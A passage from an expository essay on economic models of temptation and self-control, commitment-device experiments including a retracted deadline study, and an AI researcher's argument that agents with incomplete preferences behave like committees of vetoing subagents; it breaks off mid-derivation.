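Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from four conditions on how a person ranks menus. The first is that her ranking is complete and transitive, and the second is that it is continuous. The third, independence, means that if she prefers menu A to menu B, she still does when the same lottery might replace either one with a third menu. The fourth, set betweenness, is new. If she likes A at least as much as B, she must rank the menu that combines them no higher than A and no lower than B. A person without temptations finds the combined menu as good as the better of the two, because she can ignore the rest. A Strotz agent finds it as good as one or the other, while the woman at lunch can rank it strictly between them.

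Her ranking satisfies all four conditions if and only if the formula represents it. An observer could then work out both functions from her choices among menus. The observer finds u from menus with one meal, and finds v by changing the tempting meal while she continues to order the salad. If swapping the burger for a pizza raises the menu's value from 3 to 4, the pizza's v is 1 lower than the burger's. The two functions share a unit, so the 2 she loses through self-control can be compared with the 3 she gains from the better meal.

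Set betweenness follows from two assumptions about temptation. An option she doesn't choose never makes her better off, and only the most tempting of those options matters. Suppose she combines menus A and B, and would choose something from A while something in B tempts her most. She could make the same choice from A alone with no more temptation, so A is at least as good as the combination. She could also choose from the combination whatever she would choose from B, with the same strongest temptation as in B, so the combination is at least as good as B.

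Both assumptions can fail. Several temptations together may be harder to resist than the strongest of them alone, which would make a combined menu worse than either part. Uncertainty can make a combined menu better than either part. Suppose a woman is equally likely to crave something sweet or something savoury this afternoon, and will eat the healthiest snack that fits her craving. In the morning, she values a healthy snack at 5 and an unhealthy one at 2. A menu of fruit and crisps is worth 3.5 to her on average, and so is a menu of nuts and cake. The menu with all four is worth 5, because she will eat fruit if she craves something sweet and nuts if she craves something savoury.

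Gul and Pesendorfer mention both possibilities and exclude them, so that temptation is the only departure from the standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that set betweenness rules out some behaviour that temptation can explain. The afternoon snacks example supports their objection, since the woman's temptation is ordinary.

### Reversals without a change of preference

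The same idea can also explain the preference reversals that led economists to propose present bias. *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) extends the formula to an unlimited number of periods, where the immediate consumption available in each period tempts the person.

Suppose she can have 6 today or 9 tomorrow. She enjoys each reward in proportion to its size, discounts by δ = 0.9 a day, and has a v equal to half of whatever she consumes today. There are three things that could happen:

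| Outcome | Value on the day of the choice |
|---|---|
| She has bound herself to wait for the 9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| She is free to choose and takes the 6 | 6 |
| She is free to choose and waits for the 9 | 8.1 − 3 = 5.1 |

If she is free to choose on the day, she takes the 6. If she can decide ten days earlier, she commits to waiting, because she doesn't then have to refuse a reward she could have immediately. She ranks the three outcomes in the same order on both dates, though someone who recorded only the rewards would think her preference had reversed.

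This consistency depends on describing outcomes in more detail, so that waiting with the 6 within reach counts as a different outcome from waiting without it. Detailed enough descriptions could make almost any behaviour consistent, but the theory still rules out some behaviour because set betweenness and the other conditions limit how her menus may affect her.

The theory also makes predictions that models of a standard consumer or a Strotz agent do not. A higher credit limit can make a person worse off even if she never borrows up to it, because it increases what she could spend today. In an economy of such people, removing a limit that no one had reached can change prices and spending. Gul and Pesendorfer also find that lenders can sustain some loans when the only penalty for default is ending the contract. With standard preferences, people would default if the only punishment were exclusion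 from future borrowing.

### A game that one player solves

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) keeps two kinds of self but arrives at nearly the same mathematics. A patient long-run self exists throughout, and a new short-run self appears in each period. Both get the same utility from the current period, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In each period the long-run self first decides how much to alter the short-run self's preferences, with any alteration reducing utility, and the short-run self then acts. The model resembles Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doers but covers many kinds of decisions besides saving.

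Suppose the salad gives no pleasure at lunch but 5 units of better health later, while the burger gives 2 units of pleasure and no health benefit. Left alone, the short-run self orders the burger. If the long-run self loses 1 unit for each unit of pleasure it makes the short-run self give up, it loses 2 by getting the salad ordered. Lunch is then worth 5 − 2 = 3, which is better than the 2 from the burger. A short-run self at breakfast doesn't care about lunch, so the long-run self can choose a restaurant without burgers at that point, losing almost nothing, and lunch there is worth 5. The formula for menus gave the same values.

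The long-run self can bring about any action by giving up enough utility, so it behaves as if it chose the action directly and subtracted the utility lost to self-control. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the equilibria of the game match the solutions to this single maximisation problem. A short-run self only has to do what is best for it at the time, which takes no long chain of reasoning about later selves. In the economic applications they study, the solution is almost always unique, so the game avoids the multiple equilibria of the β–δ model.

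One application assumes that the self that withdraws cash from a bank is not the self that spends it. A person can then save as much as she would if self-control took no effort, by withdrawing little, but she will spend all of a small, unexpected sum of cash. She therefore judges a small cash gamble by what it adds to today's spending, and is much more cautious about it than about a large gamble that would affect her spending for years. Fudenberg and Levine use this to answer a puzzle raised by Matthew Rabin, who showed that if consumers in the standard economic model were as cautious about small gambles as people are in experiments, they would have to refuse extremely favourable large ones.

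The division into two selves also suggested what might affect the cost of self-control. Experiments by Shiv and Fedorikhin and by Ward and Mann had found that people resist temptation less well under cognitive load, that is, when another task occupies their minds. Fudenberg and Levine explain this by a cost that rises ever more steeply with total mental effort. For illustration, let a total effort of e cost e²/2. If another task takes L units of effort and refusing the burger takes 2, refusal adds

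(L + 2)²/2 − L²/2 = 2 + 2L

With no other task, refusing the burger lowers her payoff by 2, and she orders the salad. If L is 1, refusing the burger lowers her payoff by 4, which leaves the salad worth 1, so she orders the burger.

A rising cost also breaks Gul and Pesendorfer's independence condition and makes her choice depend on meals she doesn't order. Add a sandwich that gives 1 unit of pleasure and is worth 3.75 in all, and let L be 0. If the menu has only the salad and the sandwich, choosing the salad means refusing 1 unit of pleasure, so the salad is worth 5 − ½ = 4.5 and she orders it. Adding the burger lowers the salad's value to 5 − 2 = 3 and the sandwich's to 3.75 − ½ = 3.25, so she switches to the sandwich. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent always orders the meal with the highest u + v, so a burger she doesn't order can't make her switch. In a later paper, *Risk, Delay, and Convex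 Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine argue that rising costs also explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that no expected utility maximiser would make.

The original game's predictions depend too much on how finely the theorist divides time. If a period lasts a minute and a burger arrives two minutes after the order, the short-run self that orders will be gone before the food comes, so the burger doesn't tempt it. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, acknowledge that the standard model is too sensitive to empty periods like the wait for the burger. They show that the problem disappears if the short-run selves care a little about the future. They also add a mental resource whose level depends on how much self-control the person has used recently. These changes make the model more believable, but a theorist now has to specify how far ahead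 a short-run self looks and how fast the resource recovers.

### The same menu values, different lunches

A game between two selves can reduce to one maximisation. Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, show how to turn a single preference over menus back into a conflict when it follows Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. A planner who values meals by u + v competes with a doer who values them by v alone. Each exerts effort and wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort.

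In the salad example, the planner gains 5 − 4 = 1 by winning and the doer gains 2 − 0 = 2. In equilibrium the planner spends 2/9 and the doer 4/9, so the woman eats the burger with probability 2/3. By her morning standards, a menu with both meals is worth

⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2 = 3

which is its value under the original formula. She had seemed to pay for the effort of resisting, but here she pays to avoid giving in. The match requires that her morning self ignore the effort of the contest. If she counted the 6/9 that the two parts spend, the menu would be worth only 2⅓.

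Bénabou and Pycia argue that Gul and Pesendorfer replace the conflict between dates with a conflict within a single moment. At lunchtime, the woman's choice follows u + v while her craving follows v, so describing her fully still requires two rankings. The contest can also represent cues, such as the smell of frying, that strengthen the doer without changing the menu. If a cue makes the doer's effort twice as effective, the odds of giving in rise from 2:1 to 4:1, and the menu's value falls to 2.6.

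In *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, Dekel and Lipman (2012) get the same menu values without a contest. They model a Strotz agent who doesn't know how strong her temptation will be. Her later self maximises v + Au, where A is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a low A means a strong temptation. The salad scores 5A and the burger 2 + 2A, so she orders the salad only if A is above 2/3, which means she again eats the burger with probability 2/3.

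The match holds for every menu. Let M(A) be the highest score on the menu for a given A. As A increases slightly, M(A) rises at a rate equal to the u of the meal she orders. Averaging u over all values of A therefore gives

M(1) − M(0) = max over x of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y of v(y)

which is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. In the example it gives 5 − 2 = 3. The randomness also smooths out the sudden drop in value that occurs when the burger first becomes slightly more tempting to an ordinary Strotz agent.

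Dekel and Lipman show that making the temptation in Gul and Pesendorfer's own model random allows further possibilities. Suppose that the temptation is 2v half the time and 2v + u the other half, instead of always v. The menu with both meals is then worth 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, which is still 3 on average, but she eats the burger half the time. The temptation can be split like this in infinitely many ways, all of which fit the same preference over menus.

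The accounts differ more visibly if the menu also includes the sandwich, with u = 3.75 and v = 1, although each account still values the menu at 3.

| Account | Salad | Sandwich | Burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gul and Pesendorfer: she resists at a cost | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same with the random temptation just described | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Bénabou and Pycia: planner against doer | 33% | 0% | 67% |
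| Dekel and Lipman: random yielding | 20% | 23% | 57% |

### Counting selves from the outside

We therefore can't tell from a person's choice of restaurant whether she will resist or give in. Dekel and Lipman conclude that economists should also look at what people choose once they have the menu. In the example with two meals, the burger is 3 units worse than the salad by her morning standards. If she eats it with probability p, she loses 3p on average, and a Strotz agent would pay exactly 3p to remove the burger from the menu. Someone who would pay 2 to remove it, but never eats it when it is available, must be paying to avoid the effort of resisting. If she would pay 2 and eats it two-thirds of the time when it is available, her lapses account for the whole payment.

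Dekel and Lipman prove a general version of this. Suppose one person has self-control costs and another yields to temptation at random. If they rank single meals alike and make the same choices from every menu, the person with self-control costs wants commitment more. This is a useful test for distinguishing self-control costs from random lapses, but it can't show whether a person has one self or two. Fudenberg and Levine's two selves and Gul and Pesendorfer's single agent both have self-control costs, and random lapses could come from a contest between parts or from one agent whose cravings vary.

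Data that fit a simple Strotz agent don't establish a second self either. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that no finite set of choices can distinguish such an agent from one with a single preference and very high costs of self-control. However, a single ranking that places a combined menu strictly between the two menus it combines rules out a Strotz agent whose later preferences are certain.

Models with more selves can also reduce to a model of a single consumer. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) divides a person into an impulsive Hot self, a far-sighted Cold self and an Ego that splits a budget between them. Suppose Hot wants to spend 70 per cent of the whole budget on chocolate and Cold wants to spend 40 per cent. If Ego gives them half each, Hot buys only chocolate and Cold buys none, because each knows what the other will buy. By changing the split,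 Ego can reach any share of chocolate between 40 and 70 per cent. The person as a whole then buys what a single consumer with Ego's aims would buy, so the person's total purchases cannot reveal the more extreme purchases of the two selves.

Fudenberg and Levine accept this for their own model. They find the language of selves suggestive, but say the model could equally describe one self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems. They prefer two systems partly because of the brain scans by McClure's team, which Kable and Glimcher's experiment later called into question. The better argument for two systems is that thinking of one as controlling the other led Fudenberg and Levine to ask what happens when the controlling system is busy. A single preference can capture the answer if v grows with cognitive load, but nothing in Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions would have suggested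 this.

### Who has seen anyone choose a menu?

All these results assume a complete ranking of menus, including menus of lotteries, which nobody has ever observed. People's choices of restaurant don't isolate their preferences over menus, because they also depend on prices, location and company. Gul and Pesendorfer claim only that preferences over menus are observable in principle. They add that Strotz's theory relies on a person's expectations about her later choices, which are even harder to test directly.

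The reply is partly right. Anyone who chooses between a pension and an ordinary savings account is choosing between menus, and testing a particular temptation requires only three menus: one with the salad, one with the burger and one with both. Séverine Toussaert tested predictions of this kind in a laboratory in 2018. But choices among three menus can show only that one temptation fits the formula, not that the theorem's general conditions hold.

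A more serious limitation is that a person's choice of menu reveals what she expects to do, which may differ from what she does. A naive woman who expects to order the salad without effort values the menu with both meals at 5, and then eats the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula alone shows only that a person values menus as if she will later maximise u + v. In their first paper they add assumptions under which she does maximise it, and in the paper with many periods they assume this directly.

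For Strotz agents, they propose a test that also uses later choices. Removing an option the person would not have taken should leave the value of the menu unchanged. The naive woman fails because removing the salad, which she would not have taken, lowers her value for the menu from 5 to 2. The woman who resists at a cost also fails, because removing the uneaten burger raises the value from 3 to 5. The direction of the change thus shows whether the person has misjudged herself or finds resistance costly.

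### Better off by whose standards?

Gul and Pesendorfer see clear welfare judgements as a main advantage of their approach. If a person has one preference throughout, removing a temptation makes her better off, and there is no later self who would object.

If the person who can have 6 today or 9 tomorrow has one preference, she would agree even on the day that being bound to wait would have been better, because that is worth 8.1 and taking the 6 is worth only 6. A Strotz self would be glad that day to be free to take the 6. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that the observed choices fit both interpretations. They favour their own because it makes every choice the best one from the standpoint of every period. One can then judge whether a policy helps someone by asking only whether she would vote for it when the government introduces it.

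It is hard to see how a choice on the day could decide between the two. Suppose we offer to take the 6 away from her at that moment. To an agent with one preference, giving up the 6 while it is still within reach is worth 5.1, so she refuses. The Strotz self also refuses. We could ask whether she wishes somebody had removed the 6 yesterday, but her answer would be the kind of verbal evidence that the theory of menus was meant to do without.

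The formula also gives the craving no value of its own. A menu with only a burger is worth 2, however much she wants one at lunchtime, because v cancels out. Her craving can lower a menu's value but never raise it above the value she gives its best meal in the morning. That seems right for someone who regards her cravings as a nuisance, but it is more troubling for the Russian nobleman, whose early choices the formula would fit just as well. As a young man he would pay to remove the option of keeping his land, and we could record his later wish to keep it as a high v. The older man might reply that he has changed his mind about property, and that calling his opinion a temptation assumes the young man was right.

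## From 2002: what experiments with commitment devices found

The theories above differ on who will want a commitment device and whether it will help. Economists and psychologists have tested these theories by offering people deadlines, locked accounts and penalties, and recording who accepts and what happens next.

### Deadlines that people set for themselves

For two decades the best-known evidence was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in *Psychological Science*. In a 2001 draft, they conclude that people recognise their tendency to procrastinate and set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, but that these work less well than some deadlines set by others. Two of their studies can no longer be relied on: the course mentioned earlier, in which students who chose their own deadlines got lower grades, and a paid proofreading task.

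In the proofreading study, 60 people had three weeks to correct three documents, each with 100 mistakes. They earned 10 cents for each correction and lost $1 for each day a document was late. One group had a deadline every week, a second chose its own deadlines, and a third had only a final deadline. According to the published results, people with weekly deadlines made 136 corrections on average, while those with only a final deadline made 71. Self-set deadlines helped, but not as much as weekly ones.

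Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the study with 124 people, doubling both the pay and the penalties. When participants could set their own deadlines, about nine in ten did so for each document, choosing dates that averaged roughly 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. But the deadlines made no detectable difference to the number of corrections, the days late or the earnings. Even in the group with weekly deadlines, participants handed in only 52 per cent of the documents. An earlier run with 120 people gave nearly identical results. With about 40 people in each group, the replication could have missed a small benefit, though probably not one that nearly doubled the number of corrections.

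The original result may never have existed. Hyndman received the data files from Ariely's email account in 2006 and later passed them to Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they conclude that someone severely tampered with the proofreading data or made them up. Of the 20 people with only a final deadline, 18 made exactly the same number of corrections in each of the three documents as another participant. People who did well on one document were hardly more likely to do well on the next, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.27, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 in the replication. When participants estimated how many minutes they had worked, only 12 per cent of the original answers were round numbers, compared with 85 per cent in the replication.

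The same researchers examine the course in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026). A simple average of five marks, with full marks for participation, reproduces the final grades of every student with fixed deadlines and 36 of the 49 students who set their own. The other 13 grades differ from the average by whole numbers, and 12 of the 13 differences favour the hypothesis that spreading out deadlines improves grades. The published paper had reported that students who spread out their own deadlines did nearly as well as those with fixed deadlines. That finding does not hold when the grades are recalculated, because the students who spread out their deadlines average 84.9, compared with 88.8 for those with fixed deadlines. The students with fixed deadlines still did better overall, but two sections of a course can differ in many ways besides their deadlines.

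In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledges "serious anomalies" in the data and writes that he cannot answer the questions about them from his records and memory. Wertenbroch, who never had the data, finds the evidence of tampering convincing and has asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal had not announced a decision by early September 2026.

The replication confirmed that people demand commitment, but not that deadlines improve their work. Wertenbroch argues for keeping these two claims separate. A fully naive person would not set herself a deadline with a penalty, so the demand is evidence against full naivety. But a sophisticated person wouldn't set one that had no effect, because it could only cost her money. Together, the two results fit people who know they procrastinate but misjudge what will stop them. They also fit people who set deadlines because the experimenter invited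 them to, and who gave the penalties little thought.

Other experiments suggest that deadlines can do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 study by Nicholas Burger and colleagues, in which participants earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60 per cent succeeded when they could arrange the hours as they liked. When they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks, only about 40 per cent did. A fixed schedule removes the chance to make up for a bad week, which is a disadvantage even for someone with no present bias.

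In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2014), Bisin and Hyndman found strong demand among students for self-set deadlines but no increase in the number of tasks completed. They estimate that over 40 per cent of the students were present-biased. In the version published in 2020, they report that deadlines made performance worse. They suggest that students put off the work until just before the deadline and then found it took longer than expected. If so, the main problem was that students misjudged how long the task would take, and knowing their own β would not have corrected that.

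### Locked savings, deposits and lower pay

Three field trials gave people stronger reasons to keep their plans. Wertenbroch cites them as evidence that demand for commitment is fairly robust across settings.

In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer randomly chosen clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or a sum they had picked. The account paid no extra interest, so a client with consistent preferences had no financial reason to prefer it. A minority of the clients opened one, and average savings rose among those who were offered it. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to accept.

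This is Laibson's illiquid asset in practice, and the link with the survey answers supports his explanation. But locking savings away also protects them from relatives who ask for money. Someone who wants that protection has a conflict with her family, but her own preferences may be consistent.

In the second trial, from 2010, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman invited smokers in the Philippines to put money into an account for six months and then take a urine test. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only a small share of smokers accepted, but the whole group offered the account passed the test more often than a control group. The difference remained in a surprise test after a year.

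People who accept such a contract may be more determined to begin with, so it is important to compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't. This comparison shows a smaller effect than the contract had on those who accepted, because it also counts the people who declined. If one smoker in five accepted and the pass rate of the whole group rose by 4 percentage points, the contract would have raised the pass rate by 20 points among those who accepted, assuming the offer did nothing for the others.

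The lasting effect doesn't follow from the β–δ model alone. Once the smoker gets her deposit back, her β is the same as before and the deposit no longer restrains her. Something else must have changed, such as her physical dependence on nicotine or the confidence in her own will that Bénabou and Tirole describe.

The third trial tests present bias more directly. In 2015 Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan reported on Indian data-entry workers who were paid by the piece. The workers could choose a contract that paid the normal rate if they met a target and half that rate if they missed it. Such a contract can only lower a worker's pay for a given amount of work, yet many workers chose it repeatedly, and they produced more when they could choose it.

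Laibson's example of effort, where e costs e²/2 at once and earns e later, shows why a sophisticated worker might do so. With β = ½ she does only half of the 1 she had planned, but suppose that she can set a target T. On the day, meeting it is worth ½T − T²/2. If she misses it, she earns only e/2, so she does best with e = ¼, which is worth 1/32. She therefore meets any target for which

½T − T²/2 ≥ 1/32

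The highest such target is about 0.93. A worker who knows her β sets that target and produces almost twice as much as she would without it.

Kaur and colleagues also randomly assigned their workers' paydays. Output rose as payday approached, as one would expect if people give extra weight to immediate rewards. The workers whose output rose most before payday also tended to gain the most from the contracts, and this relationship grew stronger with experience. These results are strong support for present bias in people who have had time to learn about it. A taste for targets or a wish to please the employer could explain why someone chooses a contract that can only cost her money, but neither obviously explains why the same people would speed up before payday.

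### Takers who fail and takers who accept anything

In Anett John's later savings trial in the Philippines, clients chose a schedule of regular deposits and the penalty for missing them. John reported in 2020 that average savings rose, as in the earlier trial, but many clients defaulted and lost money. A sophisticated agent may accept a small risk of paying a penalty, since her circumstances could change, but she wouldn't knowingly choose a commitment that usually fails.

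These clients resemble the partly naive gym member who chooses too small a penalty. The worker in the effort example can make the same mistake. If her β is ½ but she believes it is 0.6, she sets a target of 1, misses it and does only ¼, half of what she would have done with no contract. A device can therefore improve outcomes on average while harming some of the people who use it, and the fact that someone chose a device is not enough to show that she is better off with it.

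Mariana Carrera and colleagues questioned in 2022 whether accepting a contract shows a wish for self-control. They offered gym members contracts that rewarded or penalised them according to how often they went. Some contracts committed people to going more often and others to going less often. Present bias gives a reason to accept the first kind, and a person who feels she exercises too much might accept the second. Many people accepted both kinds, which no single goal explains.

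The most likely explanation is that some people accept contracts without fully understanding them, value them very imprecisely or agree to whatever a researcher suggests. Suppose that 45 of 100 members accept a contract to go more often, 25 accept one to go less often, and 20 accept both. A study that offered only the first contract would report that 45 per cent want commitment, but present bias can explain the choices of only 25 of those 45 people. Most trials offer commitment in only one direction, so their take-up rates probably overstate demand. This problem affects single-agent theories of temptation as much as theories with several selves, because both rely on the same choices as evidence.

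### The commitment puzzle

If self-control problems are common, businesses should be able to make money by selling commitment. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, finds few examples of commitment that behavioural economists did not design themselves. He lists software that blocks websites, alarm clocks that jump off the bedside table, and Korean consumers who turn down free credit. In experiments, people are often willing to restrict their options but rarely willing to pay for it. In one of the exceptions he mentions, people would pay, but in most cases less than $1 a year.

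Even some apparent examples of commitment devices are doubtful. Wertenbroch found in 1998 that shoppers tend to buy sweets and similar goods in small packages, although large ones are cheaper per unit. These shoppers seem to be rationing themselves, but Laibson points out that a naive shopper would also buy a small package, because she expects to want only one serving. In a chapter of Christensen's *Time-Inconsistency, Commitment, and Learning* (2018), Christensen and Julia Nafziger add that the large package can instead be the commitment device. A sophisticated shopper may buy more than she thinks ideal so that she won't be tempted to go out later and buy even more.

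The second half of Laibson's puzzle is that firms and universities restrict people all the time, with deadlines, progress reports, compulsory attendance and bans on laptops in class, but do not advertise these restrictions. If people wanted to be restrained, one would expect these institutions to advertise the restrictions.

His solution is that people are mostly naive but learn from other people's results. In the effort example, a worker with β = ½ who is free to choose her effort does ½, which is worth ½ − ⅛ = 0.375 by her calm standards. If a strict employer gets her to do 1, the job is worth 1 − ½ = 0.5. A naive worker who predicts her own behaviour expects to do 1 in either job, so strict supervision doesn't appeal to her. But if she looks instead at how well people have done at each firm, she sees 0.5 at the strict one and 0.375 at the other, and joins the strict one without needing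 to know why its staff do better. Competition therefore rewards the strict firm, which has no reason to mention its rules.

Laibson calls this a model-free equilibrium because workers forecast their well-being from past results rather than from a model of their own behaviour. It explains both halves of the puzzle with ordinary present bias, and it implies that commitment will be scarce in private life, where no employer sets the rules. However, employers also need deadlines and supervision when workers have perfect self-control but would rather do less work for the same pay. Strict workplaces are therefore weak evidence for present bias unless the strictness can be shown to make the workers themselves better off.

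Christensen offers a different explanation, which applies even to people who know themselves perfectly. In her model the effort that a task requires is uncertain, and the only commitment device is a fee for not doing it. Suppose that exercise always brings a benefit of 8 but takes an effort of 6 on good days and 14 on bad days, which are equally likely. A person with β = ½ never goes if she is left to herself. The smallest fee that gets her to go on good days is 2, but she then has to pay it on bad days, when she is right to stay at home. By her calm standards the contract is worth

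½ × (8 − 6) − ½ × 2 = 0

A fee of 10 would make her go every day, which is worth 8 − 10 = −2 on average. She gains nothing from either fee, although both contracts are free to sign. If bad days were any more common than good ones, both fees would make her worse off.

This could explain why few smokers accept a contract that sends their deposit to charity. It is less convincing where a seller can return the money. If the gym lowered its membership charge by 1, which is what she pays in fees on average, the contract would be worth 1 to her.

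People may also be unwilling to pay much because they have little to gain. In the effort example, a person who does β instead of 1 loses a fraction (1 − β)² of the value she could have had. This is a quarter if β is ½ but only 1 per cent if β is 0.9. Recent meta-analyses put β between 0.64 and 0.86 for choices about things other than money, such as work, so the loss is between 2 and 13 per cent. Avoiding that is worth paying for, but not worth a high price. For choices about money, the estimates are between 0.91 and 0.97, so the loss is below 1 per cent.

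The timing of payment also affects how much people will pay for commitment. In the original exercise example, being bound to go tomorrow is worth 2 units tomorrow. A person with β = ½ would pay up to 2 for it if she could pay tomorrow, but only 1 if she had to pay today. Present-biased customers will therefore pay less for commitment when sellers charge in advance.

### Wanting a temptation removed and resisting it anyway

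None of these explanations settles whether people who want commitment expect to give in to temptation. Séverine Toussaert designed her 2018 experiment to find out. Participants did a tedious task for pay, with a sensational story as the temptation. Before they started, they ranked three conditions: working without access to the story, having to read it, and deciding for themselves during the task. She also asked what they expected to do.

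A Strotz agent who expects to resist the story gains nothing from removing it. But Toussaert found that a substantial minority of participants preferred to work without the story even though they expected to resist it, and almost all of them did resist when they had the choice. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula predicts this pattern, and Fudenberg and Levine's two-selves model fits it equally well.

*The Conceptual Foundations of Self-Control and its Link to Impulsivity and Attention* (Cobb-Clark, Silva-Goncalves and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design for an online study of Australian adults. Of the 819 people who began, 443 completed all four weekly sessions. Participants had to watch a slowly changing number and, when prompted, type in the last one they had seen. About ten times in 45 minutes, they got the chance to take a break and watch funny videos. Each minute of break lowered their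 pay by about 8 cents on average.

A week before starting, participants ranked three conditions: only one break, every break that came up, or deciding each time. They also stated how many minutes of extra work, up to ten, they would do to get their first choice instead of a lower one. The researchers then set the required number of minutes at random, so nobody could gain by overstating or understating the amount. They put most participants in the condition of deciding each time, regardless of their ranking, which let them compare participants' expectations with their behaviour.

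Of the 443 people, 200 (45 per cent) preferred to have only one break and would do extra work to get it. In earlier laboratory experiments with similar tasks, 12 to 43 per cent of participants wanted commitment. The 200 people gave quite different accounts of what they would do without it.

| What participants expected and did | Number | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted only one break and expected to depart from their ideal number without that limit | 62 | Strotz's sophisticated planner |
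| Wanted only one break, expected to keep to their ideal number and did so, or took fewer | 71 | Gul and Pesendorfer's agent |
| Wanted only one break, expected to keep to their ideal number but took more | 67 | Neither: they wanted help but overestimated themselves |
| Did not want to pay for having only one break | 243 | Consistent preferences, or full naivety |

About a third of the people who wanted commitment thus behaved as Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. Another third expected to resist temptation but failed, whereas Toussaert's participants had almost always predicted their own behavior correctly. A theory in which people have accurate foresight can't explain the second group, whether it gives them one preference or several selves.

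These classifications depend on what people said they expected to do. The questions about how many breaks they would like and how many they would take came one after the other, so some people may have given the same answer to both to appear consistent. Participants could also have preferred a single break because they didn't want ten interruptions. If everyone had ranked the three conditions at random, a third would have put the single break first. The observed 45 per cent is clearly higher, but it might still include many people with no firm preference.

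The study's most surprising result is that present bias had almost no correlation with demand for commitment. Participants divided extra work between the third and fourth sessions, first a week before the third session and then again on the day. Those who moved work to the fourth session in the second decision counted as present-biased. The correlation between this measure and demand for commitment was −0.04. For a similar measure with money it was +0.04, and neither differed significantly from zero.

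In the β–δ model, greater present bias should increase demand for commitment only among people who know about their bias. If the most biased participants were also the most naive, their naivety could cancel out the effect of their bias. Noise in the measurements of bias and demand can also hide a real relationship. Kaur and colleagues, who found a relationship, observed the same workers for about a year, while Cobb-Clark and colleagues had only a few decisions from each person.

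A questionnaire in the first session provides some support for the role of self-knowledge. People who rated their own self-control more highly were slightly more likely to want commitment (a correlation of 0.10). If commitment were mainly for people who think they have weak wills, the correlation should have been negative. Cobb-Clark and colleagues suggest that judging one's own self-control and asking for commitment both take self-awareness, whereas present bias doesn't. But these ratings account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in demand.

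All of these experiments treat a person's choices as the outcome of whatever conflict she has, and none observes the parts themselves. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on the Hot, Cold and Ego selves contains a mathematical model and no experiment. For evidence, it cites a 2020 study by Laurens Cherchye and colleagues, who found that people's purchases of healthy food decline from January to December and also vary over the week. Cherchye and colleagues modeled this with a healthy and an unhealthy self whose relative weights change over time. But they let the weights change arbitrarily, so their model describes the pattern without explaining it. A shopper with only one self who makes a resolution each January and gradually forgets it would make the same purchases.

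If people kept Hot's and Cold's budgets apart, for example with an envelope of money for treats, one could test Liu and colleagues' own prediction about what Hot and Cold buy. The model implies that people would buy nothing sensible from that envelope and no treats with the rest of their money. But someone with one set of preferences who follows the labels on her envelopes would do the same.

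## From 2017: committees of subagents, vetoes and contracts

The theories tested in those experiments start from people whose choices look inconsistent. Some artificial intelligence researchers instead start from a system that wastes nothing and ask whether it must behave like a single expected utility maximiser. The traditional argument that it must relies on the money pump, which works on circular preferences. But preferences can also be incomplete, leaving some pairs of options unranked, and an agent with incomplete preferences may act more like a committee.

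### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is an agent that chooses among four pizzas. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either one alone. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free. No trader can pump money out of this agent, since its preferences never run in a circle.

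A committee of two would make the same choices if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushroom, and either could veto a change.

| Pizza | Utility to the pepperoni member | Utility to the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a change if neither member's utility falls. It will go from cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both, but one member always vetoes swapping one topping for the other. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles.

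The order dimension of an agent's preferences is the smallest number of committee members needed to represent them. An agent that always wants more toppings but never gives up one for another needs one member for each topping. Yet an agent with no preference among a hundred pizzas needs only two members, one who ranks them in some order and one who ranks them in reverse. The order dimension is therefore a poor measure of how divided an agent is.

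The agent's choices don't identify the members either. Replacing the two in the table with two who like both toppings, one preferring pepperoni and the other mushroom, would not change the committee's choices. So the argument supports only a descriptive reading of "subagent". Wentworth goes further and bets that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several negotiating optimisers than like one. The argument about vetoes is not evidence for this, though it may be true. A commenter on his post suggests that real minds don't need unanimity, and that only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision matter. This would make the committee more like the protectors in Sotala's account of Eric.

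A single agent who finds switching a slight nuisance would also keep whichever topping it had. We can test for this by offering pizzas in two sizes. Let P and M be the utilities of a small pepperoni and a small mushroom pizza, let P′ and M′ be the utilities of the large ones, and let n be the cost of switching. If the agent always trades a small pizza for a large one with the same topping, then P′ − P and M′ − M are both greater than n. Adding them and rearranging gives

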